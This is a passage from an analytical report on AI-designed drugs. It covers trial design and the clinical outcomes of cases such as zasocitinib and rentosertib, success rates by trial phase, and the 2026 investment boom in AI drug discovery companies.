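At the April conference, Jaderberg said he looked forward to "seeing the efficacy of these molecules". A first trial may show very little of it. In a traditional Phase 1 cancer trial, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients try the same dose, and if two do, the doctors stop increasing it. This is a cautious way to find a tolerable dose, but the groups are too small to measure risk well. If a dose caused severe side effects in 20% of patients, there would still be a 51% chance that none of the first three had one.

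The trial could, however, test some of Isomorphic's claims about its chemistry. Jaderberg's stated goal is an "exquisitely engineered molecule". According to 凤凰网, he defined this as a compound designed from scratch to act on its target as specified, with as little toxicity as possible. Blood samples would show how long the drug lasts in the body, and tumour samples could show whether it reaches and affects its target. Doctors would also see any side effects that animal studies missed.

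Outsiders could best judge the engine from these results if Isomorphic published its predictions beforehand. Suppose its models predicted that half of the drug would remain in the blood after 12 hours, but the trial found that half was gone after three. The drug might still be usable at a higher dose, but the prediction would have been wrong. If the company published only the trial results, outsiders would learn how the molecule behaved but not whether the models had predicted it.

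A single success would be weak evidence that the engine produces better drugs. On the Lilly figures, about 54% of drugs pass Phase 1. Even if IsoDDE raised that to 80%, a pass would be only about 1.5 times as likely as without it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because blocking the target might be harmful even if the molecule is well designed.

The choice of target also affects how impressive a success would be. If existing drugs already act on the same protein, a drug that shrinks tumours would show only that Isomorphic can design a working molecule, which many companies can do. A drug that worked through a previously unknown pocket would be much stronger evidence that the engine works, because chemists would have had no earlier molecule to copy. Isomorphic says it has designed molecules that bind in such pockets, but does not say whether any are among its lead projects.

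A trial in healthy volunteers often lasts about a year, and one in cancer patients two years or more. Even if Isomorphic treated its first cancer patient in December 2026, it might not have full results until late 2028 or later, although companies often publish partial results sooner.

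## How AI-designed drugs have fared in trials

Isomorphic has not tested a drug in people, so the only evidence on how AI-designed drugs do in patients comes from other companies. As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. They were a few months from a decision on one drug, though whether it counts as discovered or designed by AI is disputed. At least two others were in Phase 3 trials.

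### What counts as an AI drug

The industry has no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. AI may have picked the target, designed the molecule, helped chemists choose among thousands of compounds, or found a new use for an old drug. A trial of an AI-designed molecule mainly tests the chemistry if existing drugs already act on the same target, but it also tests a prediction about the disease if AI chose the target.

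Under the loosest definition, AI has already produced an approved treatment, by helping to find a new use for a drug that chemists had designed years earlier without it. In February 2020 BenevolentAI, a London company, used its software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis pill that Eli Lilly already sold, might help people with severe COVID-19. In a trial of 1,525 hospital patients, 8% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. The FDA approved the use in 2022.

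*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes another borderline case, a personalised cancer treatment from Moderna and MSD whose Phase 3 trial has met its goals. The companies use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour the treatment should attack, but this is not the same as discovering a drug.

The table sorts the best-known cases by what the computer contributed.

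| Drug and developer | Condition | What the computer did | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Succeeded in Phase 3; FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | In Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Promising small Phase 2a trial; in Phase 3 |
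| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Inherited bowel polyps | Found a new use for an existing molecule | Fewer polyps in a small trial without a placebo |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an existing molecule | Dropped after Phase 2 |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Chose the target | Did not work in Phase 2a |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Chose the target | Failed in an early trial |
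| DSP-1181 (Exscientia) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed a molecule for a known target | Dropped after Phase 1 |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Leukaemia | Helped design the molecule | Stopped in Phase 1 after two deaths |

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the closest to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by using machine learning and simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The simulation software came from Schrödinger, the American company that makes FEP+, a physics-based program that Isomorphic compared its own affinity estimates against. The compound dates from 2020, and Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, has said he would not call it the first approved AI drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

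The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals inside immune cells. Nimbus took little risk on the target, because Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown with its pill Sotyktu that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. The hard part was making the drug selective, because one that also blocks TYK2's close relatives, such as JAK1, can cause serious side effects. Nimbus argued that its molecule was more selective than Sotyktu and that doctors could therefore safely use higher doses, BioPharma Dive reported.

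Researchers estimated that, at the doses patients take, zasocitinib inhibits the TYK2 pathway by about 91% over a day, compared with 24% for Sotyktu, according to an interview in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*. These figures come from laboratory measurements and a model of drug levels in the body, so a trial still had to confirm that the difference mattered.

Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus in a deal announced in December 2022. According to LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), Phase 3 was expected to begin in 2023. Takeda ran two main trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries, according to AJMC (2025), the news site of the *American Journal of Managed Care*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. About 25% to 33% of patients on the drug had completely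 clear skin, and more than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit to week 60, AJMC (2026) reported.

A third trial compared the two TYK2 drugs directly. Takeda randomly assigned 606 patients to one pill or the other for 16 weeks, without telling them or their doctors which. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients and Sotyktu 14%, with similar tolerability. In a trial this size, that gap is far too large to be chance. Zasocitinib had already beaten another approved pill, Amgen's Otezla, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA has given the application a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027.

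This is the best evidence so far that computer-aided design can produce a better drug. The two pills act on the same target in the same disease, so the difference between them comes from the molecule and its dose. The result is weaker evidence for AI itself, because much of the design work relied on physics-based simulation. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI contributed by letting researchers design and screen many more compounds.

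Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, when the design work was essentially finished. Takeda's application did not reach the FDA until 2026, even though every major trial succeeded.

Generate Biomedicines, an American company, is trying something similar with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. It acts on TSLP, a protein that triggers inflammation in the airways. Patients already take another antibody against TSLP once a month. Generate used AI to make one that binds very tightly and lasts long enough to be injected every six months. Two Phase 3 trials should enrol 786 people each, and the main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

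### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a much more demanding test of AI drug design because AI supplied both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Patients live an average of three to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the damage without stopping it, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial. Rentosertib blocks the enzyme TNIK, which one of the lead investigators said nobody had linked to fibrosis before.

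In the Phase 2a trial, doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks (BiopharmaTrend, *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF*, 2025). The trial mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

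An increase in lung capacity is striking in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, where the best drugs only slow the decline, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in lung capacity of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres in the high-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 in the placebo group. Combining these results gives a difference between the groups of 119 millilitres, with an interval from roughly −10 to 250. The drug may work very well, but chance could still explain the result.

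Patients on the highest dose reported less coughing, but the quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. Serious side effects from the drug were uncommon. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment, Drug Discovery and Development reported.

Insilico treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib on 9 September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year. If the patients are split evenly, the groups will be about nine times as large as in the earlier trial and the averages about three times as precise. Xu and colleagues had called for a trial in patients from around the world, but this one is limited to China. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

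Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the company's average time from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate at 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. That speed can be measured without a clinical trial, but the company says it doesn't matter if the drugs can't be shown to work in patients.

### Recursion and the failures

Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, uses robots to photograph millions of cells, some with a disease-causing genetic defect. It then uses models to look for compounds that make the defective cells resemble healthy ones, so it doesn't need to know in advance which target a drug should act on. Several of its first drugs were molecules that others had already made.

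Recursion tested REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of abnormal blood vessels that can bleed into the brain. In the trial, 62 patients received one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug was safe, and lesions appeared to shrink on brain scans in some patients on the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. It also ended its programmes for neurofibromatosis type 2, an inherited disease that causes tumours on nerves, and for the gut infection *C. difficile*.

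Recursion's most encouraging result is for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which hundreds of polyps grow in the bowel and, if untreated, almost always lead to cancer. Takeda originally developed the drug, REC-4881, to treat cancer. In December 2025 Recursion reported that the total amount of polyps in 12 patients had fallen by a median of 43% after 13 weeks. The trial had no placebo group, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction the drug caused, but polyps in this disease seldom shrink on their own.

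The first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials was DSP-1181, from the British company Exscientia, in January 2020. Exscientia's partner dropped it within about two years, and Exscientia merged with Recursion in 2024. IntuitionLabs, a software company that reviews the field, lists two more failures. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, missed its efficacy goals in April 2023, and Schrödinger stopped developing its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the drug contributed to two deaths. Schrödinger's methods had also helped produce zasocitinib, a much better drug.

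Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for ALS, but its drug did not get beyond an early trial. Apart from SGR-2921, these drugs mostly failed for lack of benefit. BEN-2293 and REC-994 were safe enough to continue testing, but they did not help patients enough to justify it.

### Success rates by phase

The overall record of AI drugs is more useful than individual cases, which can support almost any view. The main study, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), is by researchers at Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy. It counted the trials that AI-focused biotech companies and their partners had completed by December 2023. The table compares those trials' results with two sets of ordinary success rates: the Eli Lilly figures from 2010 that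 earlier calculations used, and the rough figures the FDA gives the public.

| | AI-derived drugs that passed | 95% confidence interval | Lilly figure | FDA figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 54% | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 34% | About 33% |

The Phase 1 result looks impressive compared with the Lilly figure or the historical range of 40% to 65% cited in Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024), but less so compared with the FDA's figure of 70%. If ordinary drugs pass at that rate, a group of 24 would do at least this well about 4% of the time by luck.

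The drugs in the sample may also have been unusually likely to pass Phase 1. Before 2020, most AI-derived drugs in trials were existing molecules with a proposed new use, and these still made up around 15% of the total in 2023, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*. Doctors often already know a safe dose of such a drug, which gives it an advantage in Phase 1. Companies also decide for themselves whether to call a drug AI-discovered and whether a Phase 1 result is good enough to continue. A young company with one drug and impatient investors may continue after a result that would lead a large drug company to stop.

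Ten Phase 2 trials are too few to show whether AI-derived drugs do better than ordinary ones. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate twice that of ordinary drugs or less than half of it. Researchers would need about 70 completed Phase 2 trials to tell a true success rate of 50% from the usual 34% with reasonable confidence.

There is good reason to expect AI-designed drugs to have a smaller advantage in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as how long it lasts in the body and whether it damages the liver, and drug designers have long records of these properties to train models on. Jayatunga and colleagues interpret their Phase 1 result as a sign that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties. A drug can even pass Phase 1 because it has no effect on the body. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether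 acting on the target helps patients, which is hard to predict from a molecule's structure.

Still, a higher pass rate in Phase 1 would be valuable if it held up. By the Lilly figures, an ordinary drug entering trials has about a 12% chance of approval. Raising only the Phase 1 rate to 88% would increase that to 19%. If ordinary drugs pass Phase 1 70% of the time, the chance of approval rises only from 15% to 19%. Both calculations assume that the extra drugs reaching Phase 2 do as well there as the rest.

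### What a better success rate is worth

Suppose a company takes ten drugs into trials and each has a 10% chance of approval. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so the company has a 65% chance of at least one approval. If better design doubles each drug's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one approval rises to 89%:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 65%

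1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 89%

A company with ordinary drugs would need about 21 to reach 89%. At the trial costs used earlier to estimate Isomorphic's spending, the extra 11 would cost about $1.1 billion. The true saving would be smaller because better drugs would reach the expensive Phase 3 trials more often.

This calculation assumes that each drug succeeds or fails independently, but ten drugs from one design engine, as Isomorphic's would be, could share its mistakes. Suppose there is an even chance that the engine's predictions hold up in people. If they do, each drug has a 35% chance of approval, and if they don't, each has 5%. Each drug still has a 20% chance on average, but the company is more likely to end up with no approvals, or with several, than if the drugs were independent.

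| | 10% each, independent | 20% each, independent | 20% on average, shared engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected approvals | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 65% | 89% | 69% |
| Chance of at least two | 26% | 62% | 50% |

The shared risk cancels most of the improvement in the chance of getting at least one drug. Choosing related targets has the same effect. If ten drugs act on one inflammatory pathway and blocking it doesn't help, all ten will fail. A company can reduce this risk by spreading its drugs across unrelated diseases and by staggering its trials, so that designers can learn from an early failure what to fix in the later drugs.

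### Whether molecules are the bottleneck

Many people in the industry doubt that better molecules will raise success rates much. Andreas Bender and colleagues make the most thorough version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (*Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, 2026), where they call the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They note in the supplementary material that finding a ligand involves only some of the properties that matter in finding a drug.

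David Shaywitz, one of Bender's co-authors, sets out the reasoning in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). The group modelled what would happen if drug companies improved the speed, cost or success rate of each stage by the same amount. Higher success rates in trials, particularly around Phase 2, made the most difference. Yet much of the work on AI focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of clean data for that task. Protein folding suited AI unusually well because models could learn from decades of reliable experimental results. Data on disease is much worse. A result from one type of cell at one drug concentration may not hold in a patient, or even in another laboratory.

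That also means more data won't necessarily help. In an earlier article with the same main title, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021) warned against separating data from the hypothesis and method behind it. According to Primack and Rychlewski, the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe wrote of cell data that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up", and he was unsure whether anyone could.

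If trials are the bottleneck, faster design could make the industry less efficient for a while. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares AI to a sports car in a queue for a single toll booth. He was responding to an essay by the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who believes in AI for biology but expects an abundance of new drug candidates to reduce research productivity. Companies would pay to test many more drugs, and if the same proportion worked, hospitals and patients willing to join trials would become scarcer.

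A common argument is that better molecules will fail less often. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay argues that AI won't remove the need for trials but could reduce failures in them, partly by predicting safety better. This is reasonable, but better safety predictions would prevent only some failures. In a 2016 count of drugs that had failed in Phases 2 and 3, Richard Harrison attributed 52% of failures to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety. If 66% of drugs fail in Phase 2 and a quarter of those failures are due to toxicity, preventing half of the toxic failures would raise the success rate from 34% to about 42%. Drug companies would welcome that gain, but most drugs would still fail in Phase 2.

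Better molecules could also prevent some efficacy failures. A drug may fail because the target was wrong, or because too little of the drug reached the target or it didn't stay there long enough. In 2012 Paul Morgan and colleagues at Pfizer reviewed 44 of the company's Phase 2 programmes and found that in 43% nobody could tell whether the trial had properly tested the target. A more potent or longer-lasting molecule would at least have given a clear answer. Without zasocitinib, for example, Sotyktu's modest results could easily have persuaded people that blocking TYK2 was only modestly useful.

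Some targets also have strong biological evidence behind them but are hard to design drugs for. Researchers linked KRAS, the protein with the cryptic pocket, to cancer in the early 1980s, but the first drug to use that pocket reached patients only in 2021, mainly because chemists struggled to find a molecule that worked. An engine that can find hidden pockets and design ligands for them would be most useful for targets like this.

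The sceptics are probably right about the average drug, since most failures in patients come from biology that no current model predicts well. But a company could improve its odds considerably by choosing targets where genetics or an existing drug has already shown that the biology is right, and only the chemistry is still difficult. Such targets are limited, and every other company with good design software will want them too.

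AI might eventually help with the biology too. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth expects improvements in Phases 2 and 3 as companies use AI to understand what drives diseases and to choose targets. Robert Nelsen, an investor at Arch Venture Partners, told Primack and Rychlewski that this would need much more data on cells and populations. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, feared that AI would help mainly with the statistics and paperwork in trials, and that companies would still have the slow work of opening hundreds of sites and recruiting patients.

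Some companies are trying to predict trial results by simulating a drug's effects before testing it in people, as KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes. The article opens with del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. Many expected it to succeed, but it missed its goal in a late-stage trial in September 2026. A simulation that reliably predicted such failures would be worth more to the industry than a faster way to design molecules.

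## The 2026 boom in AI drug discovery financing

Despite the thin record in trials, investors put about $10.7 billion into private AI drug discovery companies between January and late November 2026. Isomorphic raised two thirds of it, $7.1 billion, in its Series B and Series C.

### How much the sector raised

The $10.7 billion total combines figures from two sources. Cure (2026), a New York organisation that supports health start-ups, lists 36 rounds of at least $10 million from January to October. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports three more in November.

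| Period in 2026 | Rounds | Total ($ million) | Isomorphic ($ million) | Everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 8 | 989 | 0 | 989 |
| April to June | 8 | 2,302 | 2,100 | 202 |
| July to September | 18 | 1,815 | 0 | 1,815 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 5 | 5,587 | 5,000 | 587 |
| Total | 39 | 10,693 | 7,100 | 3,593 |

The median round was $48 million and the average was $274 million. Leaving out Isomorphic's round hardly changes the median but lowers the average to $97 million.

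Earendil Labs, which designs antibodies, raised $787 million in the first quarter, about four fifths of that quarter's total. Without Earendil and Isomorphic, the companies on the list raised only $404 million in the first half. From July the money was spread more widely, with 22 rounds worth $2.4 billion, excluding Isomorphic.

Some of that increase may come from better record-keeping, because Cure first published its list in July and may have missed earlier rounds. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) counted seven AI companies that raised at least $200 million in the first half of 2026, while Cure lists two. BioCentury also defines AI companies broadly, including any biotech that describes AI, machine learning or computer vision as a core part of its strategy.

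Estimates for earlier years vary just as much. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI in drug discovery market?* (2026), by New Market Pitch, which sells market research, covers a fairly short list of deals. Riccio's *AI in Drug Development* (2025) uses PitchBook's broader data, in which 62.5% of the deals were for AI tools and services that other drug developers use. Kulkarni's *Market Map* gives a much higher figure for "biotechnology AI".

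| Source | Period | Rounds | Total | Total without Isomorphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Market Pitch | 2024 | 15 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Kulkarni | 2024 | not given | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| New Market Pitch | 2025 | 31 | $2.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Riccio | Year to November 2025 | 135 | $3.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Cure and Dogum | January to 23 November 2026 | 39 | $10.7 billion | $3.6 billion |

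The rest of the sector raised roughly 40% to 70% more in 2026 than the two 2025 figures. That is strong growth, but much less than the headline total suggests, and the lists differ too much for a precise comparison. At one point in 2026, New Market Pitch concluded that investors had moved away from very large rounds. Its total for the year to that point was $308 million, so it must have left out Earendil's $787 million.

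Alphabet itself supplied part of the $7.1 billion. The earlier estimate from Alphabet's accounts puts outside investors' share of the Series B at no more than $558 million, less than Earendil raised.

### The share of all biotech funding

Estimates of financing across all of biotech also differ. BioPharma Dive (2026) counted $9.1 billion for the first half, but it tracks only companies backed by 26 particular venture firms. J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) gives $16.3 billion across 235 rounds. That total seems to leave out Isomorphic, because the bank's second-quarter figure for all of Europe, $1.5 billion, is smaller than the Series B. BiopharmIQ's *H1 2026 Private Bio/Pharma Funding* (2026) gives $20.3 billion across 366 rounds.

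BioCentury found that AI companies accounted for about 24% of the biotech rounds with a disclosed amount. Their share of the money is harder to establish, but if Isomorphic was one of BioCentury's seven large AI fundraisers, those seven alone raised at least $3.3 billion, or 16% of BiopharmIQ's total.

AI companies were three times as likely as other biotechs to raise $200 million or more, but only a few did, and the median round for AI companies was smaller than for other biotechs.

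### The largest rounds and listings

The table compares the Series B with other large deals. Some of the companies in it raised money by listing on a stock exchange and selling shares to the public.

| Company | Date | Amount | Round and main investors | Stage | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altos Labs | January 2022 | $3 billion | Launch; Arch Venture Partners and others | Laboratory research | Rejuvenating cells |
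| Xaira Therapeutics | April 2024 | $1 billion | Launch; Arch and Foresite | No drug in trials at launch | Designing proteins and modelling cells |
| Lila Sciences | March 2025 | $200 million | Launch; Flagship Pioneering and others | Laboratory research | Automated laboratories directed by AI |
| Insilico Medicine | December 2025 | $293 million | Hong Kong listing; Lilly and Tencent among the buyers | Phase 3 since September 2026 | Choosing targets and designing small molecules |
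| Generate Biomedicines | 2026 | $400 million | US listing | Phase 3 | Designing antibodies |
| Earendil Labs | March 2026 | $787 million | Several rounds; Dimension, DST Global and others | Not stated | Designing antibodies |
| Isomorphic Labs | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Series B; Thrive | Preclinical | Designing small molecules and biologics |
| Chai Discovery | July 2026 | $400 million | Series C; Index Ventures | Works with drug companies | Designing antibodies and small molecules |
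| Anew Labs | September 2026 | $290 million | First outside round; HSG, IDG and Hillhouse | Not stated | Predicting structures and designing molecules |
| Enveda | September 2026 | $311 million | Series E; Catalio | Mid-stage trials | Finding drugs in natural compounds |
| Pathos AI | October 2026 | $237 million | Series E; Bristol Myers Squibb | Several drugs in trials | Selecting drugs and the patients likely to respond |
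| Boltz | November 2026 | $110 million | Series A; Bessemer | Sells access to its models | Predicting structures and designing molecules |

Isomorphic's Series B was almost as large as the table's other six private fundraisings from 2026 combined. Isomorphic, Altos and Xaira had no drugs in trials when they raised their money. BioPharma Dive's *Biotech startups are built on venture capital. Track funding rounds here* (2024) warns that these three companies account for much of the money in its "drug discovery" category.

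Anew Labs has the ownership structure most similar to Isomorphic's. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, formed it as an internal research team in 2021, the year Alphabet set up Isomorphic, and later separated it as a drug company with outside shareholders. Anew is valued at $1.5 billion, including the new money, and ByteDance owns 56% of it. The equivalent figures for Isomorphic are not public.

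Valuations did not rise fastest at the companies with the most clinical evidence. Enveda's doubled to about $2 billion after two of its drugs gave positive early results. Pathos's rose from $1.6 billion in spring 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2025 Biopharma VC Trends* (2025), to about $3 billion in October 2026. Chai's nearly tripled to $3.8 billion in seven months, although its business is designing molecules with partners such as Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis.

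### Why so much money came in

Technology investors had far more to spend than biotech investors. Axios (2026) reported that US companies across all sectors raised $412.7 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year. Deals of $100 million or more accounted for over 81% of it. Moving 1% of the total into AI drug discovery would supply $4.1 billion, more than all the companies on Cure's list raised in the same six months. LifeSciVC's *Stay Humble* (2026) describes biotech as a small part of a venture market that AI increasingly dominates.

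The lists of investors support this explanation. Chai's backers include Sequoia, Thrive and OpenAI, all better known for technology than for medicine. The chip maker Nvidia's venture arm invested in three other companies on Cure's list, Proxima, Superluminal and Basecamp Research. These investors may expect to profit from new drugs, but Nvidia also benefits if drug designers need more of its chips.

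Better models gave investors specific technology to back. According to Cure, Chai's second model designed antibodies from scratch with a "double-digit" success rate in laboratory tests. If each design independently has a 10% chance of working, a laboratory needs to test only 22 for a 90% chance of at least one success. That could save months of screening, although an antibody that binds its target may still make a poor drug.

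There is also some evidence of demand for the models. Dogum reports that Boltz has partnerships with six of the world's 20 largest drug companies and that use by its paying customers has grown 50-fold since June. The company didn't give a starting figure, so the growth could be from very little. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Building biology native data infrastructure for the AI era* (2026) cites IsoDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3 as a sign of progress, but Bessemer is Boltz's lead investor and profits from enthusiasm about such models.

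Still, models had been improving for years before 2026, so their improvement better explains which companies attracted money than why so much arrived at once. Riccio also warned that further progress depends on better data, much of which organisations keep to themselves, and more computing power won't solve that problem.

Expiring patents are another common explanation. When a drug's patents run out, cheaper copies can take most of its sales. Several of the industry's best-selling drugs face this before the end of the decade, so drug companies need replacements. J.P. Morgan counted 80 acquisitions of drug developers in the first half of 2026, with $96 billion paid upfront in cash.

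A molecule that AI designs today would arrive far too late to fill that gap, since discovery and testing usually take more than a decade. Large drug companies accordingly pay more for drugs that are closer to market. In J.P. Morgan's data, their median upfront payment was $700 million for rights to a Phase 3 drug, compared with $40 million for a preclinical one and $62 million for a deal based on a technology platform or early discovery work.

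Patents probably help AI companies indirectly, by making it easier for their investors to sell at a profit. HSBC Innovation Banking's *2026 Mid-Year Healthcare Venture Report* (2026) counted 19 acquisitions of venture-backed companies at the preclinical stage or in Phase 1 over 18 months, with a median upfront price of $1 billion. Such sales give investors more reason to fund early research, whether or not it uses AI.

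Start-ups gained two more possible buyers in Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for the eight-month-old Coefficient Bio. It later bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, and took over its drug projects. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October to help build AI agents that connect scientific findings with decisions about drug development. Anthropic has also invested in Basecamp, and OpenAI has invested in Chai.

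Such purchases can raise the price of similar companies, because founders can cite them in negotiations. But Earendil and Isomorphic had completed or begun their large spring rounds by the time the laboratories' interest was well established, so that interest cannot have started the boom. The laboratories could also harm start-ups that sell general software for reading papers or planning experiments, which now have to compete with the developers of the models they may rely on.

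State investors made a smaller contribution. Galen Growth, a health technology research firm, argues that governments have begun to treat the ability to design medicines as part of their national security and industrial strength. Besides the three state-backed investors in Isomorphic, the NATO Innovation Fund invested in Basecamp, a Shanghai state fund in Anew, and the Korea Development Bank in Galux, a protein design company. State investors usually joined rounds led by private investors, but the British Business Bank led a £25 million extension of a round at Alchemab, a London antibody company. State money may have helped keep particular companies in a country, but there is little sign that it caused the overall increase.

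The best-supported cause of the boom is the amount of money investors wanted to put into AI. The other proposed causes help explain why some of that money went into drugs, but none of them would have produced a $5 billion round by itself.

### Caution in the rest of biotech

Most biotech investors, by contrast, favored more established companies. BioPharma Dive found that 42 of the 68 companies that raised money in the first half of 2026 already had a drug in human trials. Ashwin Singhania of the accountancy firm Ernst & Young told the publication that money for new companies and first-time founders was scarcer than five years earlier, and that where future early research would come from was "a grave concern".

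Biotech companies raised $4.4 billion in seed and Series A rounds, usually their first two, down 15% from a year earlier, while total biotech venture funding rose 22%. BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) found that there were fewer of these rounds than in any other first half in a decade. In J.P. Morgan's data, companies raising a Series B or later round took 71% of the money, up from 62% in 2025.

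The labels "Series A" and "Series B" can make investors seem to be taking more risk than they are. Ben Zercher of PitchBook said in BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026) that many of the companies raising very large Series A and B rounds were at least five years old and had "relatively mature operations". Isomorphic was also five years old when it raised its Series B.

J.P. Morgan put the median round at $22 million for companies still working on a platform or early discovery and $73 million for those in Phase 3. Isomorphic's Series B was about 95 times the early-stage median. George El-Helou, an analyst at the data firm GlobalData, said in Indian Pharma Post's *Biopharma funding rebounds in 2026, but capital flows to lower-risk assets* (2026) that the preference for later-stage drugs was leaving early-stage platforms "stranded". Isomorphic would resemble those companies without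 Alphabet's backing.

Chinese companies also offered drug companies a growing supply of molecules. In the first half of the year, their molecules accounted for 42% of the deals in which large drug companies paid at least $50 million upfront for rights to a drug, and for 68% of the upfront money in those deals. A Western start-up that designs a molecule with AI must therefore compete with Chinese molecules that may already have trial data.

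HSBC was more optimistic about early research. It said traditional venture firms were more willing to take risks and wrote that good sale prices had pushed investors "back toward pre-clinical deals", with smaller investments. This could be an early sign of a recovery that BioCentury's figures do not yet show. The two sources also divide the market differently, since a company can be preclinical at Series B or have a drug in trials at Series A.

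### The 2021 peak and what followed

AI drug discovery had already been through one boom. XtalPi, a Chinese company that combines AI with physics-based simulation, raised $318.8 million in 2020, according to Citeline's *Finance Watch*. Recursion listed in New York in April 2021, selling $436 million of shares at $18 each, and the price passed $40 that summer. Exscientia followed in October, raising about $510 million, including a private share sale alongside the listing. BenevolentAI listed in Amsterdam in April 2022 by merging with a publicly traded shell company, in a deal that valued it at about €1.5 billion.

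By then the wider market was already falling. Investors had bought heavily into biotech during the pandemic, then sold as interest rates rose and distant profits became less attractive. The main American biotech share index lost more than 60% between February 2021 and May 2022. According to J.P. Morgan, venture funding for all drug developers fell from about $45 billion in 2021 to $23 billion in 2023. *AI Biotech Funding* (IntuitionLabs, 2025) also describes a sharp decline in funding for AI biotech, citing a Crunchbase total of $4.8 billion for 2023.

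Disappointing drugs made matters worse. BenevolentAI cut about half its staff in 2023, a month after its eczema treatment failed, and left the stock exchange in 2025. Exscientia was worth about $2.6 billion at its listing price, but Recursion offered only $688 million for it in 2024. Recursion paid in its own shares, which had also lost much of their value. After Recursion dropped several drugs and cut a fifth of its staff, its shares ended 2025 about three quarters below their listing price.

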